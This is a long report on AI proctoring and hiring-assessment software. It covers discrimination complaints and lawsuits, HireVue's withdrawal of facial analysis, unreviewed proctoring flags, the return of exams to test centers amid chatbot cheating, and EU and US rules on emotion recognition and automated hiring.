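Accuracy did matter in Robin Pocornie's complaint. She was studying for a master's degree at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam when her exams moved online, and Proctorio repeatedly failed to detect her face. She ended up taking exams with a lamp shining straight at her, which her white classmates, as far as she knew, did not have to do. In 2022, with the support of the Racism and Technology Center, a Dutch campaign group, she took the university to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which rules on complaints under the country's equal-treatment laws. She complained about VU and not Proctorio because VU provided her education and required her to use the software.

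Under ordinary rules she would probably have lost at once. To prove that the software treated her worse because of her skin color, she needed to compare her exam sessions with other students', and only the university and its vendor had access to those records.

EU equality law addresses this problem by dividing the burden of proof. The person complaining must first establish facts that support a presumption of discrimination. If she does, the other side must prove that it did not discriminate. The first step is much easier than proving the whole case, but an unsupported suspicion isn't enough.

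Pocornie presented her own trouble with the software and research showing that face detection often works less well on darker skin. Either alone might not have been enough, because one student's login problems could have many causes, and a general finding about face detection does not show that this program failed this student. In its interim decision of December 7, 2022, the Institute held that together they justified a presumption of indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage. The Institute had not yet found that VU discriminated, and gave it ten weeks to produce evidence that it had not.

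VU then submitted an analysis of the records from the exams. On October 17, 2023, the Institute decided that VU had rebutted the presumption, since the evidence did not show that Proctorio had worked worse for Pocornie because of her skin color.

The Institute had ruled only on one student's exams, though people reported the decision as Proctorio's vindication. A program can lose track of darker faces more often on average and still work about normally for one student. The session records covered only that student's exams, so they provide very little evidence about anyone else's. Research on groups was enough to make the university explain itself, but the evidence about the student then ended the case. A complaint on behalf of many students might have gone differently, since the university would have needed to explain any gap between groups.

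The Institute did fault VU for how it handled her complaint. A university has a duty to investigate carefully when a student reports that its exam software may be discriminating, and VU had not done so. The records that eventually cleared VU probably existed when she first complained. If VU had examined them then, she might have had an answer without a formal case, and the university might have learned sooner whether its other Black students had the same trouble.

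The Institute's decisions are not legally binding, and this one gave Pocornie no compensation. The interim decision is the most useful part for others because it established that a student without access to the software or its records can present enough evidence to make a university produce them.

### Direct claims against vendors

Test takers sued the vendors ProctorU and Proctorio directly under the Illinois biometric law, which applies to any company that collects biometric data, no matter who chose the software. Proctorio denied the claims.

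In February 2025, technical failures badly disrupted a bar exam that the State Bar of California held partly online and partly in person through ProctorU, by then operating as Meazure Learning. The bar sued, and in July 2026 the company agreed to pay $5.25 million and give up an unpaid invoice for $1.36 million, as the ABA Journal reported in *California State Bar settles suit with vendor over troubled exam*. The dispute was not about face analysis or behavior flags. A customer with a contract can show what it paid for and what it received without proving anything about an algorithm.

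The people who took that exam had no such contract to negotiate, and they filed a class action against ProctorU the same month. According to the ABA Journal's *Judge grants stay in February 2025 California bar examinees' case against ProctorU*, both sides later asked Judge Jon Tigar to pause the case so they could try mediation, and he agreed.

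## What vendors and their customers withdrew, kept and brought back

No US court ordered HireVue, ProctorU or Proctorio to stop analyzing faces or behavior. HireVue and ProctorU each voluntarily dropped a disputed feature, in 2020 and 2021, and kept selling the rest. Since then, chatbots that can answer interview and exam questions have given employers and exam bodies a new reason to monitor people closely. Some vendors now sell checks on job applicants much like the ones HireVue dropped, while several exam bodies have stopped monitoring by webcam and returned to test centers.

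### Why HireVue dropped the face

HireVue stopped putting facial analysis into new assessments in March 2020 but did not announce the change until January 12, 2021. By the company's account in the Illinois settlement, it retired the last of its older models that used facial analysis in February 2023. Someone who read the announcement and took a HireVue interview in 2022 could therefore have been scored by one of these models while reasonably believing that no software would analyze their face.

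The company gave two reasons. It told SHRM that its language analysis had improved so much that "visual analysis no longer significantly added value to the assessments." Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, said the visual part "wasn't worth the concern it was causing people."

The first reason is believable, since HireVue put the gain from nonverbal data at about 0.25 percent in most jobs. But it also dropped the feature for jobs with a lot of customer contact, where it put the gain at 4 percent. Public concern probably explains that part of the decision better.

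EPIC had complained to the FTC, and Illinois had passed the first US law requiring applicants' consent before software analyzed their video interviews. Neither forced HireVue to stop analyzing faces, but Kahn reported that the company did so partly in response to the criticism. Campaigners can claim some credit, though they were lucky in their target, because HireVue could give up facial analysis and lose almost nothing. It kept automated scoring, which EPIC had also attacked and which customers were paying for.

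Nothing changed for most of those customers. Parker told Kahn that only about 20 percent used the automated scoring and that the rest had people review the recordings. Recruiters who did use the scores could still play the video. HireVue had stopped scoring applicants' smiles, but employers could still see them and hold them against the applicant.

EPIC objected that HireVue would continue to analyze speech, intonation and behavior, and that this posed similar risks to privacy and fairness. HireVue was still scoring pauses and tone of voice, but it was checking them for bias and later dropped both.

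### The audit HireVue released with the news

Along with the announcement, HireVue released the results of an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). The firm's founder, Cathy O'Neil, is a mathematician best known for *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a 2016 book about the harm algorithms can do. Hiring her was more reassuring than hiring a friendly consultant would have been. HireVue was also among the first companies to pay an outsider to check its algorithms for bias.

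The auditors talked to job seekers, employers and the data scientists who built the models. According to Kahn, they mostly approved of HireVue's efforts against bias but recommended that it investigate how the system assessed people with different accents. They also found that minority candidates were more likely to give very short answers, such as a single word or "I don't know". The software had trouble scoring these, so it sent a disproportionate number of minority candidates to human reviewers. Human review is a sensible fallback, but it meant that minority candidates more often missed out on the consistency HireVue was selling.

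Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, also concluded from the audit that some groups may be less comfortable than others with being interviewed by software. The usual test for adverse impact can miss this. Suppose an employer invites 100 people from each of two groups, and 90 finish the interview in one group but 60 in the other. If half of those who finish pass, both groups have a pass rate of 50 percent. Measured against everyone invited, the rates are 45 percent and 30 percent, and the second is two-thirds of the first, below the four-fifths line.

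The dispute was over how much the audit covered. HireVue publicized the conclusion that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues." ORCAA clarified that it had examined one representative use, the pre-built assessments for candidates early in their careers, and had not comprehensively audited the company's algorithms. HireVue had thousands of customized models, and a good fairness result for one pre-built assessment is weak evidence about a model fitted to a particular bank's sales staff. It is no evidence about whether either of them predicts job performance.

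HireVue kept using the sentence without the qualification. Its 2025 explainability statement described the audit as "a detailed analysis of our AI technology and algorithms" and did not mention the single use case. Its 2026 guide for corporate buyers put the same sentence first in the answer to whether anyone had independently audited HireVue for bias. The company updates its models about once a year, so that answer was about software several generations old.

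HireVue has since commissioned other audits, including an audit of its psychological methods by Landers Workforce Science, and says that outsiders now audit it for bias every year. The results of those yearly audits would be much more useful to a buyer than the 2021 quotation.

### What HireVue scores now

A typical HireVue assessment now has four to six interview questions and two or three short games, and takes 15 to 25 minutes. To score an interview answer, software from Rev.ai first turns the speech into text. A language model, which HireVue adapted from one that Facebook released, then turns the text into a list of 768 numbers that represent its meaning. A final model turns those numbers into a rating for one of the 19 competencies, such as adaptability. Training penalizes this final model for differences between demographic groups as well as for disagreeing with the raters.

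HireVue can also explain a score to some extent, and more simply than anyone could have explained one built on thousands of facial measurements. It removes a sentence or phrase from the answer, scores the answer again and measures how much the score changes. This method showed that phrases such as "deal with challenges" raised the adaptability score.

Scoring just the transcript avoids the objections that applied only to analysis of the face and voice. Glasses, or a bookshelf or lamp behind the applicant, can't change the score if the transcript stays the same. Partial facial paralysis can't change it either, unless it affects the applicant's speech.

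HireVue's claims about character have changed less than the data it analyzes. Its report card included "willingness to learn" in 2019, and its interview models still measure it. In 2019 EPIC complained that the company claimed to reveal applicants' "emotional intelligence", and in 2026 HireVue listed that among the things its games can assess. The games have a better basis than facial analysis had. HireVue trains its game models on people who have also taken an established psychological test, so the results can be checked against that test. The interview models are still checked by whether they agree with trained raters, which does not show whether high scorers do the job better.

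Removing the face has also made the transcript much more important, because the software has nothing else to go on. The standard measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

HireVue reports that Rev.ai's average transcription error rate for English in the United States is under 10 percent, compared with 15 to 25 percent for the other services it tested and 5 to 10 percent for human transcribers. The rate was between 7 and 10 percent for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants. HireVue gives no rate for non-native English speakers. It says only that Rev.ai made fewer errors for them than the other services did, so their rate could be 8 percent or 25 percent.

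An average error rate can be low even if the system hardly works for a few people. If 2 percent of applicants had an error rate of 50 percent and everyone else had 9 percent, the average would be 9.8 percent, and HireVue could still truthfully call it under 10. Deaf speakers and people with some speech impairments could easily be in that 2 percent, but HireVue gives no figure for them. The rate also counts every wrong word equally, even one that changes the meaning of an answer, such as when an applicant says "I led the team" and the software transcribes "I left the team".

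HireVue sends answers with too little usable speech to a human reviewer, including answers from people its software can't understand. This safeguard should catch a nearly empty transcript but may miss a long one full of wrong words, like the gibberish that MyInterview's software produced from German.

Applicants can also opt out of AI scoring and have a recruiter rate their answers on the same scale. That is probably the best choice for someone whose speech the software transcribes badly, but they have to know about the transcription problem and trust that a busy recruiter won't hold the extra work against them. HireVue says that opting out does not exclude anyone from the hiring process.

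One of HireVue's newer products, AI Interviewer, scores the voice again, for a narrower purpose. It holds a spoken conversation with the applicant, using OpenAI's language models to write questions and summarize the answers, and it can rate the applicant's English, including fluency and pronunciation. In 2021 Parker had told SHRM, "We're not analyzing their accent or their diction."

For a call-center job in English, intelligible speech is part of the work, so measuring it makes far more sense than guessing at personality from tone. But a candidate can also get a lower pronunciation score for an accent that customers would easily understand, and ORCAA had told the company to look into accents, among other things.

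Employers can also have HireVue's software summarize interviews without scoring them. According to HireVue, its Interview Insights feature uses Anthropic's Claude to summarize recorded answers and pick out behaviors from the rating scales. A recruiter who reads the summary instead of watching the recording still relies on software to select which parts of the answer they see.

### ProctorU and the flags nobody checked

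On May 24, 2021, ProctorU announced that it would stop selling exam monitoring without human proctors. Its parent company, Meazure Learning, gave three reasons in a press release, *ProctorU to Discontinue Exam Integrity Services That Rely Exclusively on AI* (2021): schools were not reviewing the software's flags consistently, the flags could unfairly implicate students, and reviewing them was too much work for instructors.

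The most damaging figure was the share of AI-flagged sessions that schools and testing bodies had reviewed, only about 11 percent. ProctorU added that an audit at the University of Iowa had found a similar share, 14 percent, though EFF had described the Iowa figure as a share of faculty members, not of flagged sessions. By either description, most flags went unreviewed.

In the earlier example of 1,000 exam takers, the software flags 16 cheats and 98 honest people. If instructors opened 11 percent of the flagged sessions at random, they would review 12 or 13 and find about two of the cheats. About 87 honest students would have flags that nobody had checked. Instructors who treat unchecked flags as evidence would get these students in trouble for no reason. Ignoring those flags would avoid that harm, but the software would then do very little.

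ProctorU blamed the workload, estimating that reviewing a 60-minute exam for a class of 150 could take nine hours. That is 3.6 minutes per student, so the estimate assumes that the instructor skips through most of each recording, since watching everything would take 150 hours.

ProctorU stood to gain from this argument. Trained people already conducted nearly 95 percent of its sessions, so it was giving up few of them, and it could now advertise itself as the largest test security provider with a trained proctor for every session. In its press release, the company dismissed the alternative as "record-and-ignore" proctoring, which was roughly what cheaper rivals sold.

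ProctorU's 11 percent figure may be right despite the company's interest. It came from the company's own data and reflected badly on a service it had been selling, and the Iowa audit is consistent with it. The company's other claim is more doubtful. Its chief executive, Scott McFarland, said that people could recognize an attempt to cheat but that computers "aren't so good at that." At Twente, human reviewers caught one cheat out of six, and Duolingo's trained proctors at first accepted half of the fake alerts planted among their cases. A proctor can tell that a barking dog is harmless, one of ProctorU's own examples, but detecting cheating is much harder.

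ProctorU had withdrawn the option of using the software without a human proctor, but its proctors continued to get alerts from it.

### Chatbots in the interview

When HireVue chose to score only words, its software became more vulnerable to applicants who get their answers elsewhere. Built In describes how an applicant can now keep a chatbot open during a remote interview, let it transcribe the question and read out its answer within seconds. If the software scores only the transcript, the same words get the same score whether the applicant or a chatbot wrote them. HireVue says its language model is hard to fool with keywords, but an applicant with a chatbot can read out a complete answer instead.

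HireVue recommends that employers allow unlimited preparation time and unlimited attempts at each question. These settings help nervous applicants, but they also give dishonest ones time to consult a chatbot.

HireVue's *Do Cheaters Prosper* (2025) reported that ChatGPT was not significantly helping people cheat, though the company expected ChatGPT to improve and was exploring ways to respond. It cited a study by the consulting firm Aon, in which ChatGPT did well on numeric, verbal and logical tests but had mixed results on other assessment exercises. HireVue has since started selling what it calls an integrity layer.

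HireVue's *The integrity layer that helps identify cheating in the hiring process* lists checks like those students faced in online exams in 2020. The software takes snapshots of the candidate, detects when they leave the browser window, and can limit copying and pasting. It is also meant to confirm that the same person is present throughout, though in 2019 HireVue defended itself by saying that it never tried to identify anyone. HireVue doesn't explain whether software or a recruiter now compares the snapshots. Gaze tracking is not on the list, and HireVue tells customers not to treat any single behavior as proof of fraud.

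Other vendors go further. Talview offers employers close to the full exam-proctoring package: a 360-degree scan of the candidate's surroundings, a second camera, face matching against an ID, and a lockdown browser. The judge who ruled against Cleveland State's scan applied a constitutional limit on government searches, which would not stop a private employer from asking for a room scan.

A small company called InterviewFlowAI has brought back the analysis of facial expressions. In Munjal, *We just launched cheating detection in AI screening interviews*, it announced that its software analyzes eye movements to tell reading from "natural recall", along with facial expressions and "engagement signals". One launch post isn't evidence of how many employers use such a product, but it shows that vendors can revive the old inference for a new purpose. InterviewFlowAI's software uses the face to judge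 whether candidates are honest, whereas HireVue's once used it to predict how well they would work. Honesty is no easier to see in a face than future job performance.

Phenom, a larger recruitment software company, launched a fraud detector that matches faces and voices across interviews. According to HRTech Cube's *Phenom Launches First Fraud Detection AI Agent*, the detector also flags unnatural pauses and overly formal language as possible signs that an applicant is using a chatbot. This could wrongly flag people who stutter, who pause in unusual places, and people who learned English at school, who often speak it formally. The software also suggests follow-up questions during the interview, which seems fairer than judging applicants by their pauses, because those who did the work they describe can usually say more about it.

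Vendors quote numbers that make cheating sound very common, but most of them measure something else. HireVue says that half of candidates used AI while applying, but acknowledges that using it to polish an application isn't necessarily fraud. A report from Fabric, which sells AI interviews, found that 59 percent of hiring managers suspected candidates of using AI during live assessments, as SHRM reported in 2026. That figure measures suspicion, not how many candidates used AI. BriefGlance's *AI Hiring's Integrity Crisis* reports that 35 percent of the cheating attempts detected by the testing company CodeSignal involved frequently looking off-screen. This covers only sessions that CodeSignal had already flagged, so an employer can't use it to estimate how many people who look away are cheating.

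Cheating is also harder to define in an interview. An exam usually has rules about notes, but an applicant who glances at a page of facts about the company has broken no rule unless the employer made one. At a webinar covered in HireVue's *Mitigating cheating and enhancing candidate experience in the era of AI*, a product manager described a continuum from practicing with a coach to reading out AI-generated answers. Employers use AI too. In HireVue's *2026 AI in Hiring Report* (2026), 77 percent of HR leaders used it at least weekly, up from 54 percent in 2024.

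Gaze checks may already target the wrong kind of cheating. SHRM describes overlay tools that put AI-generated answers on the candidate's own screen, hidden from the interviewer even during screen sharing. A candidate using one has much less reason to look away, so the software would be more likely to flag an honest applicant who looks at the ceiling to think than one who is cheating.

An applicant wrongly flagged by these systems may never hear about it, because an employer that suspects cheating can simply choose someone else.

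The Illinois biometric law has had some effect on the new products. BrightHire, which sells interview software, asks candidates for explicit consent before its deepfake check because that check uses facial geometry and a voice fingerprint. Its test for scripted answers needs only the audio, and BrightHire doesn't require the same opt-in for it. The scripted-answer test is probably the greater risk to an honest applicant who sounds rehearsed.

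Washington State University's human resources office recommends against using AI detection tools in hiring because of their limitations, and notes that Vanderbilt, Northwestern and several other universities have disabled or advised against them. It tells search committees to listen for signs of AI use, such as vague or overly polished answers. Committees can misjudge these signs too, but they can ask another question before deciding. Some employers have gone back to assessing candidates in person.

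### Back to the test center

Exam bodies had the same problem with more at stake, and several ended or sharply restricted remote exams. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a British-based body with more than 500,000 students, stopped selling new remote bookings for its on-demand exams in November 2025. Since March 2026 it has also held its other exams in centers, except in countries where it has none. One diploma, in sustainability, stays remote everywhere. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* says the restrictions will last "for the foreseeable future".

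ACCA's own explanation refers only to evolving technology. Semafor's *Accountancy exams go in-person as AI cheating soars* (2025) cites a student who told the Financial Times that people photographed the questions and gave them to an AI. ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, said cheats were "probably working at a quicker pace" than the association, according to The Hans India's *ACCA Ends Online Exams Over AI Cheating Concerns*.

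Most of the students inconvenienced by the return to test centers were honest. PQ magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* reported complaints that Northern Ireland had one center and Devon and Cornwall had none, and one student faced a 280-mile round trip. Others thought there had been a lot of cheating in remote exams and blamed the cheats for the change.

The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which owns the LSAT, the main US law school entrance test, did the same that year. It had moved the test online in 2020 and since 2023 had let people choose between testing at home and at a test center. In August 2025 it suspended the online test in mainland China after reports of widespread, systematic cheating, according to The National Jurist's *LSAC to end remote LSAT starting August 2026 over security concerns*. In February 2026 it announced that nearly everyone would have to test in person from August.

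LSAC reported in *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (2026) that remote test takers were 40 percent of the total but accounted for most of the score holds, meaning results that LSAC delays, often while it looks into a possible problem. A remote test taker was therefore more than one and a half times as likely as someone in a center to have a score held. That doesn't prove that remote test takers cheated more, since a recording made at home may give reviewers more to query. Either way, an honest person who tested at home was more likely to have to wait for a result.

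LSAC also found that 93 percent of the people who took the domestic test in November 2025 lived within an hour of a center, and 99.7 percent within three hours. People can ask to test remotely if they are more than 180 miles or three hours' drive from a center with space. So can some disabled people, such as those who need a human reader, which would disturb others in the room. According to ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal*, people who still test at home face tighter security and a live human proctor.

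The change went ahead in August 2026, though not smoothly. Test Ninjas' *Exam Feedback* reports that a display fault removed the dividers between sections for some people and that LSAC granted retakes. LSAC had introduced new test software at the same time, so the centers may not have caused the fault. In early December, LSAT Lab's *LSAT Test Dates 2026 & 2027* (2026) listed the January 2027 test as in person in every region.

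Technical failures, as well as cheating, gave customers reason to leave. Britain's royal colleges of physicians moved their membership exams back to centers for 2026 after failures at their exam supplier and its proctoring company disrupted two sittings. The Federation of the Royal Colleges of Physicians of the UK noted in *Delivery of MRCP(UK) written examinations and SCEs from 2026* that such failures were not exclusive to its provider.

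These decisions were about remote exams as a whole, so they can't be attributed to software that analyzes faces or eyes. But the exam bodies had years of experience with remote supervision and decided that it was not secure or reliable enough. Students had objected in 2020 that remote proctoring led to accusations against honest people, while the exam bodies dropped it because it missed too many cheaters. The bar exam in California and the experiment at Twente suggest that both complaints were justified.

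The move is not universal. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales still allows some online exams, and the Association of Taxation Technicians requires webcam monitoring and bans AI tools, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley. The British government wants a fully remote English test for the Home Office, its immigration department. The organization behind IELTS, the largest English-language test, withdrew its bid to run it over security fears, Times Higher Education's *IELTS pulls Home Office bid over remote testing security fears* (2026) reported in March. In *Remote or in person, assessments must be secure*, Dalrymple (2026) argues on behalf of the testing company PSI that several layers of security can give candidates more choice without reducing trust. PSI sells remote exams, but its point about access is valid for candidates who face a 280-mile round trip.

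People cheat in test centers too. Brand listed mirrors and formulas written up people's arms, and Caveon's undercover test takers got away with most of their tricks in person as well as online. Smart glasses are the newest worry. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) quotes an assessment expert who called a case in New Zealand "the tip of the iceberg". Tes' *Exam boards race to train staff to stop cheating using wearable tech* (2026) reports that Ofqual, England's exam regulator, has told exam boards to train invigilators before the summer 2027 exams to spot wearable technology. An invigilator in the hall can ask to look at a pair of glasses, which is hard to do through a webcam.

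## Laws written since

HireVue gave up facial analysis voluntarily, and nothing stopped a smaller company such as InterviewFlowAI from selling it again. Lawmakers in the European Union and several US states have since written rules that apply across the market. The EU banned employers and schools from using AI to infer emotions. The states have mostly allowed this but require employers to disclose it, ask permission or take responsibility for discriminatory results.

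### The four conditions of the EU ban

The ban is Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act. Marassi notes that it was missing from the Commission's original 2021 proposal, so lawmakers added it during the negotiations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published two days after the ban took effect, set out four conditions that must all be met. Someone must sell an AI system, put it into service or use it; the system must infer emotions; it must do so in a workplace or an educational institution; and it must not be intended for medical or safety reasons.

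Because the law covers both selling and using these systems, a vendor and its customer are each responsible for their own part. For years, proctoring companies told critics that the university was responsible, a defense that would be much weaker under this law.

The Commission reads "emotions" broadly, to include embarrassment, satisfaction and amusement as well as anger and fear. Intentions count too, and a vendor can't get around the ban by saying that its software detects an angry "attitude". But the ban covers only software that works from biometric data, meaning data about someone's body or behavior, such as their face, voice, heartbeat or way of typing.

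The AI Act's definition of biometric data is wider than the GDPR's because it includes data that can't be used to identify anyone. HireVue's standard answer to its American critics, that it never tried to identify applicants, would be irrelevant under the AI Act.

"Workplace" includes hiring and probation, and "educational institution" includes admissions tests, online courses and vocational training. It is less clear whether the ban protects people taking a professional body's exams. The Commission says educational institutions are normally accredited and can award certificates, which describes a university better than an association that mainly examines people who studied elsewhere.

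The exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers only uses that involve a certified medical device, so an employer can't rely on it to scan staff for burnout or depression. Helping an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions is acceptable. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not protecting property "against theft or fraud". An employer could measure the stress of someone operating dangerous machinery, but not use the results to judge the person's work. Catching exam cheats or dishonest applicants seems unlikely to qualify as safety.

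### Where the line falls

The Commission illustrated the ban with examples. In this table, "outside the ban" means that Article 5(1)(f) doesn't apply, though other laws might.

| What the software does | Position |
|---|---|
| Records that someone is smiling | Outside the ban |
| Concludes that an employee or applicant is happy | Banned |
| Records that an employee raised her voice | Outside the ban |
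| Concludes from her voice that she is angry | Banned |
| Concludes from a customer's voice that the customer is angry | Outside the ban |
| Infers emotion from the way an employee types | Banned |
| Infers emotion from written text alone | Outside the ban |
| Detects that a driver is tired | Outside the ban |
| Tracks a student's eyes in an online exam to detect unauthorized material | Outside the ban |
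| Uses the same eye tracking to detect anxiety | Banned |

Under EU law, a recruiter's software may measure how loudly an applicant speaks but may not conclude that she is nervous. HireVue's 2014 patent application proposed detecting nervousness from the voice, a feature employers could not now use on applicants in the EU. HireVue's newer AI Interviewer can rate pronunciation, which the ban doesn't cover because pronunciation isn't an emotion.

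Fatigue falls outside the Act's definition of emotion recognition because the Act treats tiredness and pain as physical states. That makes sense for a system that prompts a lorry driver to take a break, but the exclusion isn't limited to drivers. Software that marked a job applicant as tired would apparently escape the ban too, although tired people's faces probably vary as much as sad people's do.

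The Commission's example about text, which concerns software that judges the tone of an article, has the largest commercial consequences. HireVue scores transcripts of spoken answers. A voice recording is biometric, but a transcript containing only the words is much more like an article, which suggests that the ban doesn't cover scoring it. The ban would apply if the software also counted the pauses and inferred anxiety from them.

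Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention biometric data or intentions. The Commission took both from the Act's separate definition of "emotion recognition systems", arguing that the Act's rules on emotion should have a similar scope. This reading is sensible, but the Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur also stresses on its page *Prohibited practices* that applying the ban requires assessing each case.

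It is unclear whether the ban covers some of the software in earlier disputes. Retorio's program inferred personality traits such as conscientiousness from video. A trait isn't an emotion in the ordinary sense, and none of the Commission's examples settles whether it is close enough for the ban to apply. The argument for falling outside the ban would be even stronger for a model that predicted sales directly from muscle movements without labeling any feeling, though the science behind it could be just as weak.

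Exam software that infers "suspicion" looks riskier for its vendor. In one example, the Commission says a supermarket may use cameras to conclude that a customer is about to commit a robbery, provided that it isn't tracking employees. That condition suggests that drawing the same conclusion about an employee would be unlawful because it infers intention. If so, a program that concludes from a student's face or movements that the student is trying to cheat might also break the law, while one that only logs that the student looked away for ten seconds would not.

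A university may record where students look during an exam, but it may not use emotion recognition to infer their interest and attention. Software that reports "eyes off screen" for 20 percent of the session is therefore legally safer than software that turns the same measurement into an engagement score.

### High-risk rules for hiring and exams

Software outside the ban can still fall into the Act's "high-risk" category, which is legal to sell but comes with obligations. Denmark's digital agency gave the assessment of job applicants and exams as an example in a presentation on the Act (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, 2025). The Act's list covers software that evaluates job candidates and software that monitors students for prohibited behavior during tests. HireVue's transcript scoring fits the first description, and Proctorio's flags fit the second.

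The Act exempts some tools that only prepare a human decision, but not software that profiles people, which includes automatically evaluating their behavior or reliability. A suspicion level seems to fit that description, so a vendor probably couldn't claim the exemption by arguing that a flag is only preparatory.

Vendors of high-risk software have to assess and reduce its risks, check their data for bias, document how the system works, keep automatic logs and state its accuracy in the instructions. They also have to design it so that people can oversee it. A university that buys exam software should therefore get an accuracy figure, but the students the software flags may not see it. Vendors of hiring and exam tools generally check their own compliance, so their documents could overstate how well the tools work.

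Customers have to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The Commission mentions the risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The oversight duty could change practice more than any other. Schools had left most of ProctorU's flags unreviewed. A university that gave its instructors a list of flags but no time to watch the videos would have trouble showing that anyone was overseeing the system.

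None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27. The law moved the start date for hiring and exam software to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission had proposed the delay because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance weren't ready.

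Orrick adds that the amendments widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This removes an obstacle for vendors, who can't calculate pass rates by ethnic group without knowing applicants' ethnicity. Data protection law sharply restricts collecting that information.

The Commission has also issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The guidelines will matter most to vendors who say their software only organizes information for a human.

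Businesses that use emotion recognition where it remains legal, such as shops that analyze customers' faces, must tell people that it is being used on them, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

### Whether anyone has paid a penalty

The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. A startup with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000, which might still be enough to close it.

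There is no sign yet that anyone has paid a fine under the emotion ban. For most of the time the ban has existed, nobody could impose one. The provisions on fines applied from August 2025, but the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives August 2, 2026, as the start date for the enforcement rules. The report reviewed the list of banned practices in May 2026. Countries were still choosing their regulators when it came out, and most of those the Commission consulted thought it was too early to judge how the bans were working.

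Denmark moved quickly by comparison. In September, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices. The agency supervises several bans besides the one on emotion recognition, so the notice isn't evidence that inspectors looked for emotion recognition. A different Danish regulator handles some of the remaining bans. The Future of Privacy Forum calls enforcement across the EU "highly fragmented and decentralized", and a vendor selling in ten countries may well get ten interpretations of the rules.

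In a 2025 Commission consultation that drew 547 responses, a number of respondents proposed extending the emotion ban, particularly to migration. The Commission saw no immediate need because it had no empirical evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people, but those rules had not yet applied, so there could hardly have been any such evidence. In 2026 the EU added two other bans, on AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. Both bans start on December 2, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

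### The American states

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, which took effect in January 2020, covers employers that use AI to analyze video interviews they ask applicants to record. Before the interview, the employer must tell applicants that AI may analyze the video, explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent. If an applicant asks, the employer must delete the video within 30 days.

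An applicant in 2020 might therefore have learned that software would consider facial expressions, tone and word choice. The employer didn't have to mention that the face could count for 29 percent of the score, or offer another kind of interview to someone who refused. The law also sets no penalty and gives applicants no express right to sue, unlike the older Illinois biometric law that led to the $3.75 million HireVue settlement.

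A later amendment made employers report the race and ethnicity of applicants who do and don't advance, but only if the employer relies solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person. An employer whose recruiter glances at the ranking before approving it can argue that the requirement doesn't apply.

Since October 2020, Maryland has required employers to get an applicant's signed waiver before using a facial recognition service to create a template of the applicant's face during an interview. The law defines such a service as one used to recognize or persistently track people. Software that only measured smiles might fall outside that definition, so whether an employer needs a waiver could depend on the old disagreement over the term "facial recognition."

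An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect in January 2026. Employers may not use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion and other employment decisions if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or use ZIP codes as a stand-in for one. They must also give notice that they are using AI. The law covers scores based on a transcript as well as scores based on a face. It doesn't require employers to test the software beforehand, but an employer that never does so takes a considerable risk.

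California regulates both interviews and exams. Its Student Test Taker Privacy Protection Act, in effect since 2023, limits proctoring companies to the personal information they need to provide the service. A "Hall of Fame" video of alleged cheaters would be difficult to justify under that limit. The law restricts what the companies may do with recordings but doesn't set an accuracy standard for their flags for suspected cheating.

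Since October 2025, regulations under California's employment discrimination law have specifically covered automated hiring systems. Under these rules, analyzing an applicant's tone of voice or facial expressions may discriminate, for example against disabled people, and an employer may need to offer an accommodation. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. Whether they tested for bias, and how well, can count for or against them in a dispute. Separate privacy regulations add notice and opt-out rules from 2027 for some automated decisions, including those in hiring.

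Colorado passed the most ambitious of these laws in 2024. It required companies that make or use AI for important decisions, including hiring and education, to take reasonable care against discrimination, and it required employers to assess the software's impact. Only the state attorney general could enforce it. Lawmakers moved the start date from February 2026 to June 30, 2026, largely to give themselves another chance to rewrite the law. The 2024 text therefore shows the law's original approach but may not be what Colorado employers have to follow today.

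### Federal enforcement since 2025

Federal policy has moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws on disparate impact, the legal theory behind adverse impact claims. The theory doesn't require intent to discriminate, which makes it the one best suited to software, since a model that marks people down for speaking slowly could exclude women without anyone intending it.

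The order didn't repeal the law, so applicants can still bring disparate impact cases themselves, as the people suing Workday are doing. But an applicant who never learns her score has little chance of gathering the statistics for such a case, which a federal agency could have demanded from the employer. The order has much less effect on claims about refused accommodations, such as the captions in the Intuit complaint, because those claims don't depend on disparate impact.

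Another order, in December 2025, directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticized Colorado's by name. States are now the main source of American rules on hiring software, and the federal government opposes some of those rules.

### Banning, asking and testing

Consider an applicant whose partial facial paralysis lowers her score. The various laws would help her to different degrees.

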